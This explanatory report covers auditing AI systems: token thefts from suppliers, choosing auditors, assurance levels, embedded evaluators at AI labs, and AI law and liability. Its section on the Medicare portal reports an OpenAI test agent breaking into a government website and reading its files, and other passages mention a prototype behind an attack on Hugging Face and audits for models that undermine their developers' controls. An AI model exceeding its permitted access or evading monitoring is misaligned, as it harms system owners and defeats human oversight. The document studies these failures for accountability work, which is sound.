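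In late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again escaped. Okta is describing its own success and has products to sell, but the control is simple, and any auditor can test it in a few minutes.

Detection was harder because the theft was so fast. According to Cloudflare (2025), the thief first logged in on 12 August and spent several days finding out what the account contained. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August. Staff who responded to an export alert within ten minutes would have been too late, so a limit on large exports has to work automatically. An alarm for the first login from an unknown address would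 have given Cloudflare almost five days' warning.

Cloudflare could reconstruct all this because other logs survived. It found 104 of its own customers' access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse. It also accepted responsibility for choosing the tool and apologised to its customers. It was right to do so, but Salesloft is still accountable to Cloudflare for the tokens.

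Customers could not rely on the warnings. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft's notice that day mentioned a security issue and asked customers to reconnect, but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). At first, Salesloft indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google extended the warning to every token connected to Drift, after finding that the thief had read email in a very small number of accounts. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected but checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

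The hospital could use that first notice in an incident drill. The auditor, posing as the supplier, sends the contractor a message that mentions an unspecified issue and asks customers to reconnect the mailbox. To pass, the contractor must ask what happened, search the logs for unfamiliar addresses and tell the hospital the same day, not just reconnect the mailbox and close the ticket. If the contractor runs the assistant for 30 hospitals, the drill should also cover the theft of all 30 mailbox keys at once.

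### Auditing retirement

SpyCloud, another security company, was no longer a Salesloft customer when the theft happened. Trend Micro, which also sells security products, infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended. SpyCloud confirmed that the thief reached data about its customer relationships and that the company disconnected the token after the incident. Testing the old token in a retirement audit would have shown that it still worked.

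The auditor should therefore test keys at the system that accepts them. Even if the contractor deletes its copies of the hospital's mailbox key, a copy left in a backup will work until the mail system stops accepting it. ETSI requires operators and developers to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely when they retire a system, but that provision doesn't mention cancelling keys, so the auditor has to add this step.

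Data is harder to trace because each party has some. The firm may hold emails that customers sent in with complaints, the contractor has the logs and backups, and the model developer may have stored text sent through its API. If the hospital fine-tuned the model, the adapted copy may also contain patients' messages. The map from the acceptance audit shows where to look. For each location, the auditor asks for a record of deletion and then searches for a known item, such as the invented patient at Heron Lane.

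Some material can't or shouldn't be deleted immediately. Backups may take 90 days to expire, so the auditor notes the expiry date and checks after it that they are gone. The hospital should keep the logs for a fixed period under restricted access, because it may discover an old breach after retiring the assistant.

The best time to arrange decommissioning is before signing the contract, because a hospital that asks for deletion records after its last payment has little to bargain with. RAND lists decommissioning among the controls for the design phase as well as for operation.

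### What a small clinic can do

Many deployers could not carry out an audit like this. A clinic with six doctors and a part-time IT technician has no security staff to read logs or write injection attacks. If the full audit is required, small organisations will either go without useful tools or, more likely, use them without any audit.

The software firm has already tested the product and can share its report with the clinic and every other customer. The report helps if it specifies the version, settings and attacks tested, but no supplier's report covers the clinic's own permissions. A supplier can also pass security questionnaires and still be breached, as Salesloft was after passing hundreds of them.

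Clinics that use the same product can share an audit. Suppose a proper acceptance audit costs £40,000 and no clinic can spend more than £3,000. Twenty clinics could pay £2,000 each for an audit of a common configuration, and each would have £1,000 left for a check of its own settings. However, the result applies only to clinics that keep to the common configuration, so a clinic that adds a tool loses most of the benefit.

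Certification would spread the cost further, because the firm would pay once and include this in the product's price. But if the product were merely certified as secure, the clinic would learn little about its own mailbox.

The most practical answer is to give the assistant fewer permissions, because a system that can do less needs less auditing. If the clinic's assistant can see only the email it is answering and can only draft replies for a receptionist to send, most of the 12 paths disappear. This is less convenient, and the receptionist must still read the drafts, but the clinic no longer needs a specialist to find out how an attacker could empty the calendar.

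Even then, the clinic should run a few checks itself. In a day, the technician can list the assistant's permissions, try its key from an unapproved address, send it ten of the firm's stored attacks, switch it off and check that the previous product's keys no longer work. A clinic that can't spare that day should not let the assistant send or cancel anything without a person's approval.

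## Choosing the auditor, the access and the depth of the audit

A part-time technician can run a few checks on a clinic's assistant, but the hospital group needs a more skilled auditor who has no stake in the launch. The group also relies on an audit of the model developer, which it can't commission. How far it can trust either audit depends on who the auditor is, what the auditor may examine, and how much the auditor accepts from others without checking.

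### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Know the systems and the people | Nearly everything, all year | Weak, because their employer can overrule them | Always available, but often without AI specialists |
| Paid outside firm | Experience from many clients | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the fee and on other business | Can assign large teams |
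| Non-profit evaluator | Deep knowledge of AI models | Whatever the company agrees to | Often takes no fee, but needs the company's invitation | Small teams |
| Government institute | Knows the most capable attackers | Whatever the developer grants or the law requires | No company money, but open to political pressure | A few important models |

An internal auditor at the hospital might know that the appointments office shares one password on busy mornings, which an outsider could take weeks to discover. But the auditor may hesitate to report this in writing if the office's manager has a say in promotions. Reporting directly to the board helps, although the board may also want the system to launch.

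Non-profit evaluators are short of people. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they relied on AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

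Small teams can still cover several companies if the companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved the non-public facts that appeared in the public one. The review covers whole companies and isn't tied to a model release.

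In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that the American and British government institutes were among the outside groups that tested its o3 model before release, and that outside assessors received early versions as well as the final candidate. These institutes are unlikely to test something as small as one hospital's mailbox. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information, but they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

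The hospital would do best to hire an outside firm for the acceptance audit and use its own auditor for the yearly check on who performs which duty. If no one at the firm can write prompt injections, the firm can subcontract that work, as long as one lead auditor is accountable for the whole report.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
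| The public interface | How the product responds to attacks | Whether the model or a filter stopped an attack |
| The model without its filters | The worst the model might do if the safeguards fail | How the company uses the model internally |
| Weights, internal activity and permission to retrain | Abilities and behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out | Whether staff follow the security rules |
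| Logs, incident reports and decision records | What happened, and who approved it | What nobody wrote down |
| Interviews with staff | Shortcuts, doubts and places to look next | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

Suppose a developer claims that it stops a training run whenever a monitor raises a severe alert. An auditor can't test this claim through the public interface, and would learn from the written policy only that the rule exists. In the logs, the auditor might find 12 severe alerts but only nine stopped runs. By interviewing the night staff, the auditor might then learn something that access to the model's weights would not reveal, which is that the other three runs continued because nobody wanted to wake the manager.

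Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model reveal little about the controls around it and could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo tests models for deception and has an interest in deeper access because it offers to do the work, but the incident supports its argument.

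Deep access also creates risk, because an auditor's laptop with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Companies worry too that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, using monitored devices it supplies. They also suggest "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In the METR and Redwood pilot, the researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

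These precautions let the company see what the auditor is looking for. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works on large models, a reasonable compromise is to let the company check what leaves its premises while the auditor keeps the list of planned tests private.

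When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If the contractor won't show the hospital's auditor the list of active keys, the auditor should treat the control as failed, because leaving it out of the report would reward the contractor for refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can examine the same company and both write "we found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell these audits apart. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty", and the dates come from January 2026.

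| Level | Time and evidence | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | The best of current practice; $300,000 to $600,000 |
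| AAL-2, moderate | Months, relying mainly on direct evidence | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Near-term goal for the leading companies; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with every system, record and decision open to examination | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 with prompt investment; several million a year |
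| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 with prompt investment; several million a year |

The rule that two people must approve every export of model weights shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule and asks whether staff follow it. An AAL-2 auditor compares a sample of exports with the approvals. At AAL-3, the auditor can follow exports as they happen, across the whole company. An AAL-4 auditor checks the machines that produced the log, in case someone has falsified it.

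Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of highly capable models. This is a low standard because, by their own account, an AAL-1 audit can't detect intentional concealment and relies on the company's word for most things. It is still better than self-assessment, and readers who know the audit's level won't expect too much of it.

A $1 million AAL-2 audit is far too expensive for one hospital but a small expense for a model developer. If 5,000 organisations use the model, the audit works out at $200 each. The same researchers warn that automation may not lower the price, because auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow.

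The hospital doesn't need an AAL for its own assistant, because the scale is meant for frontier AI companies. It should still borrow the distinction between statements and evidence. For each finding, the auditor can write "the contractor told us", "we saw a record" or "we tested it ourselves". If all the findings on access keys rest on what the contractor said, a board member will know to ask for records or tests next year.

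### Four errors of scope

An audit can mislead even if its findings are accurate, because the auditor may have examined the wrong thing or not examined enough. Brundage and colleagues warn of four such errors.

An auditor may examine *the best-behaved system*. A developer would naturally offer its flagship product with all the filters on, while its researchers use a stronger model with the filters off. An audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The auditor, not the company, should choose what to examine from a complete list of running models.

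*Settings may change* after the audit, or the audited system may have different settings from the one in use. The software firm might demonstrate its assistant with the email filter on, although the filter is off in the hospital's copy. At AAL-2, auditors have to verify that the system they examine is the one in use.

*Combining safe tools can create new risks.* The hospital's search and email tools may each pass an audit, but an assistant with access to both can send one patient's results to another patient. As with EchoLeak, auditing the tools separately would not reveal how data could pass from one to the other.

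A company may also secure its product well but protect the model weights poorly. Its API might block malicious requests, limit each customer's use and withstand a month of expert attacks while a copy of the weights sits on a research server with an old password. This mistake is easy to make because customers see the product and testers can reach it most easily.

To guard against all four, the audit report should include a paragraph listing the systems, settings, connections and copies of the weights that the auditor did not examine, with the reason for each omission.

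### Who should pay the auditor?

The simplest arrangement is for the audited company to pay. It creates the risk and has the money, and the audit can start without waiting for a new law or fund. Companies already pay for financial audits, penetration tests and product testing. A paid auditor also has a contract, which can guarantee access that a volunteer would have to request. Supporters add that auditors who compete for clients will invent better and faster methods.

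The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once. Scholl expects AI auditors likewise to do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and price.

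Scholl criticizes a proposal in which developers who choose certification by a government-licensed auditor gain some protection from liability. The incentive to find a lenient auditor is strongest under that proposal because the certificate itself has value. A hospital that pays an auditor to find vulnerabilities in its own assistant has more reason to want a strict one. But Scholl also argues that some buyers may prefer a lenient auditor because other people bear much of the harm, and in a hospital those people are the patients.

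A company can shop around for a favorable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious weakness and each of three auditors has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and publishes only the best report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the auditors' results are independent. The published report is then much weaker evidence that the system is secure. A public register that lists each audit before it begins would reveal the two unpublished audits.

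Brundage and colleagues would keep paid auditors but surround them with safeguards:

- disclosure of all financial ties between auditor and company
- standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor
- waiting periods before staff move between auditor and company, in either direction
- a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation

AAL-3 goes further and requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Another option, which critics of the rating agencies also discussed, is to assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditing. The objection seems too strong, because an inspecting body could give more assignments to auditors who find more real weaknesses, and auditors would then compete to find them.

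Taking no fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to do another review. The former White House adviser David Sacks and others have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

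California lawmakers have considered two measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, on the registration, independence and accreditation of AI auditors. Anyone buying an audit in California should check which provisions are in force and from what date.

The hospital can arrange most of the protection itself. The board, not the appointments office, should choose the auditor and agree a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings. With a three-year contract, the auditor won't lose next year's work over one harsh report. The auditor should also disclose any other business with the firm or the contractor. If the hospital pays £40,000 for the audit and the software firm pays the same auditor £400,000 for consulting, the auditor has a strong reason to keep the firm happy.

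### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model during training and talk to the people making it.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

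More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter the same day, asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions include no ownership or control by leading AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings. The second condition is a problem for Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report could damage a product that Accenture helps sell.

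Choosing Accenture still has advantages. The firm can hire more people than any non-profit could, and it knows how large organisations use AI. The deal is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to announce further evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, Accenture's reports will carry more weight if an evaluator with no other business at Anthropic can check a sample of the work. The direct payment alone would keep this arrangement below AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

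#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job".

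OpenAI rejects this account. In its 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the three broke clear rules for handling sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company doesn't specify in the statement what the three did, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

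Whatever actually happened, the episode could make other employees more guarded with evaluators. A company can reduce this effect by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone outside their chain of command decide whether an employee has broken them. Evaluators need these measures as much as staff do, because an employee who is unsure of the rules will probably stay silent.

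#### OpenAI's four assessors

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that limit it |
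|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results about internal-only models |
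| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months. Transluce's work lasts six weeks from early December, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can see the raw reasoning of a few models, selected tests and many old transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

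Critics argue that this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to try. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams as well. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

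OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Screening the team also has a legitimate purpose, since a spy could apply to join it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act, but agrees that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, because a company that helps to debug a training run can't later give an independent opinion on that run.

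The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important of these limits, because an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. The complete findings still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which makes the ban less damaging, but the public will have to trust that committee to act on them.

### Holding the auditor to account

The auditor also has to be accountable for its audit. Brundage and colleagues want every report to set out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the recommendations. The hospital should also require the report to state the system's version and settings, the conditions under which each finding stops being valid, who paid for the audit, and what the auditor asked to see but didn't get. Transluce has promised to publish what it was refused and how each refusal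 affected its conclusions.

A company should be able to correct factual errors, such as a wrong date, before publication, but not change the conclusions. The auditor can keep the draft, the company's comments and the final version together so that an inspector can see which sentences changed and why. Apollo's agreement similarly lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

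Few people should see the full report, since it may contain working attacks. In the pilot by METR and Redwood, OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future. Readers unaware of a deletion may mistake a gap in the evidence for a clean result, so a public summary should at least indicate where material is missing and whether this affects the conclusion.

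| Reader | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| Hospital's board | The full report, with the unresolved risks on the first page |
| Hospital's security staff | The full report and the test data |
| Software firm | Findings about its product, with the successful attacks |
| IT contractor | Findings about accounts, keys, settings and logs |
| Patients | A short summary of what the auditor tested, what went wrong and what the hospital is doing about it |

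The auditor should disclose urgent findings without waiting for the report. If the auditor discovers that a former contractor's key still opens the mailbox, they should tell the hospital's security lead that day. The contract should also specify whom the auditor calls if the security lead doesn't act, usually a board member. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the board's safety committee.

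Each finding then needs a named person responsible for it and a deadline. The auditor should not make the repairs, because they would then be checking their own work at the next audit. If the hospital decides to leave a finding open, someone who can overrule the person responsible, such as the chief executive, should sign for it.

The auditor keeps the test records so that someone else can repeat the work. If thieves later exploit a security flaw that the audit missed, an inspector can find out whether the attack was new, whether the flaw was outside the agreed scope, or whether the auditor never ran a test that the report describes. Only the last is clearly the auditor's fault. Such reviews need real consequences, and fines alone may not be enough. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid just $745,000. Losing the right to audit would be a much greater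 threat to most firms.

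## Legal duties and liability for a breach

The hospital can demand an audit only from companies that want its business, while lawmakers can demand one from every company in their territory. Most lawmakers, however, have only required developers to secure their systems and report incidents. The table shows legal duties as of early December 2026. "In force" means that a duty already binds companies, and "enacted" means that it has become law but starts later.

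| Law or proposal | Status | Who has the duties | Does it require an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No, only testing and security |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Enacted, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | For some systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force, the rest from December 2027 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | For some products |
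| California SB 53 | In force | Large frontier developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Yes, every year |
| US federal bills | Proposed | Frontier developers | Some would |
| Australian AI Standards | Proposed | Frontier AI companies | Independent evaluation of models |

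### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on *high-risk* systems, such as those for recruitment or emergency medical triage. Article 15 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to make the system resilient against outsiders who try to change how it behaves, including through data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs that cause errors. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

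A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. A hospital that buys such a system in 2028 could receive a valid declaration of compliance from a company that no outsider has examined.

The hospital's assistant is probably not high-risk as long as it only books appointments. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its new provider. If the emergency department started using the assistant to decide which patients need urgent care, the hospital would have to meet Article 15's security requirements for a product it didn't build. The software firm would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk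 uses. Many firms will want to rule them out, so an auditor should read the terms before the hospital uses the assistant for anything new.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model against attack, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the machines it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

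A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who follow its security section state in writing which attackers their protections should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. This minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test a model's dangerous abilities, with some exceptions, but even a thorough report from them could include little about how the developer guards the weights.

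The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. A service that runs entirely on the supplier's servers may fall outside the Act, so the software firm needs to check whether its customers install any part of the assistant.

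The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, matters more to an EU hospital today. It requires the hospital and its contractor to secure patients' data and test their protections regularly, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. If a breach puts patients at risk, the hospital must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it.

### Duties in the United States

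California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. The report defends this approach on the grounds that detailed rules could lock in methods that turn out not to work, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed.

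The drawback is that each company writes the promises the state will judge it by, and can make them harder to break by keeping them vague. The definition of an incident also has a gap, because it covers theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Unless another part of the definition applied, a developer whose frontier model was stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

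New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, it requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the first of these audits will be in 2028 and describes them as compliance audits. A compliance audit compares a developer's conduct with its obligations and its own framework, so a developer that promised only weak protection for its model weights, and delivered it, might pass.

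The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

Neither the hospital nor the software firm is a frontier developer, so these American laws give them no new duties. They may still get better information from the model developer. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts for the new safety and reporting obligations.

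### The Medicare portal

Australia's proposals came after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got the server behind a Medicare statistics portal to run instructions sent through the public interface, then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact relatively minor in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

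The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, the date in San Francisco at the time.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
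| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 10 November | The government publishes the recommendations of its review |

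Both organisations had a duty to prevent the breach. OpenAI should have kept its agent within bounds, and Services Australia should have closed a security hole in an ageing portal. The hole doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it stayed open for another 88 days after the agent got in, and a criminal could have used it too.

Detection also failed at both organisations. OpenAI found the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it searched billions of old test and training runs. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email arrived. An auditor could have tested either organisation's monitoring by staging a breach.

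The government criticised OpenAI most for how it handled notification. The company waited at least 29 days after recording the breach, and told the government that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later, though some checking is reasonable because a false alarm wastes the victim's time. It also chose a mailbox that staff checked only once a day, so the email went unread for about 36 hours. The government was responsible for the delays after that.

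If the law had required OpenAI to give notice within 72 hours of 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach can also give companies a reason not to look for breaches, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they currently choose whether to report them (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

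### What Australia proposes

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies would have to secure their systems at every stage, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish a safety framework and respond to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no draft law, no start date and no threshold for which companies are covered. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

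"Independent evaluation of models" could mean much less than a security audit. Testing the agent's hacking ability would not have shown how long OpenAI took to notice a break-in. A parliamentary committee's final report comes closer to what an auditor needs. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), it recommends both evaluation and auditing, with "employee-like access" to a company's systems for evaluators.

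The government's review also made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The offence would avoid arguments over whether anyone at the company intended the harm. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps, and an audit report would be obvious evidence for either side. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. OpenAI faces no prosecution over the portal. The federal police say in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that they received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation.

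Harsh penalties could discourage companies from reporting incidents. The committee therefore wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it must disclose about an incident, while leaving them free to investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to delay a report while their lawyers edit it. But this protection would be too generous if the company held all the other evidence, so the regulator needs its own right to inspect logs.

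Britain has no equivalent law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and inadequate ways for victims to get compensation. It says Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Who pays after a breach

A fine goes to the state, so the hospital and its patients need another way to recover their losses. English law is a useful example because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, has published a statement on how that law applies to harm from AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce expects the courts to extend existing rules case by case.

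The first basis for liability is contract. The hospital can claim against the software firm for breaching their agreement, and the firm can claim against the model developer under a separate contract. The hospital usually has no contract with the model developer.

Without a contract, a claimant normally has to prove negligence. This means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and so caused the loss. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that companies that develop, deploy or operate AI without negligence will generally not be liable for the harm it causes.

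Negligence is easy to argue when a contractor forgets to cancel a key, but much harder when a malicious email gets past a filter, a model and a permission limit that belong to three organisations. Each organisation can say that the attack would have failed if another had done its job. Experts behind the statement told the Law Gazette that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants can't prove that an autonomous system's decision caused their loss. If the hospital's logs don't show what text the model received, its claim may fail for that reason alone.

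A claimant who proves carelessness may still lose. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss to someone with no contract or other close relationship with the defendant. The cost of rebooking thousands of appointments could count as purely financial loss.

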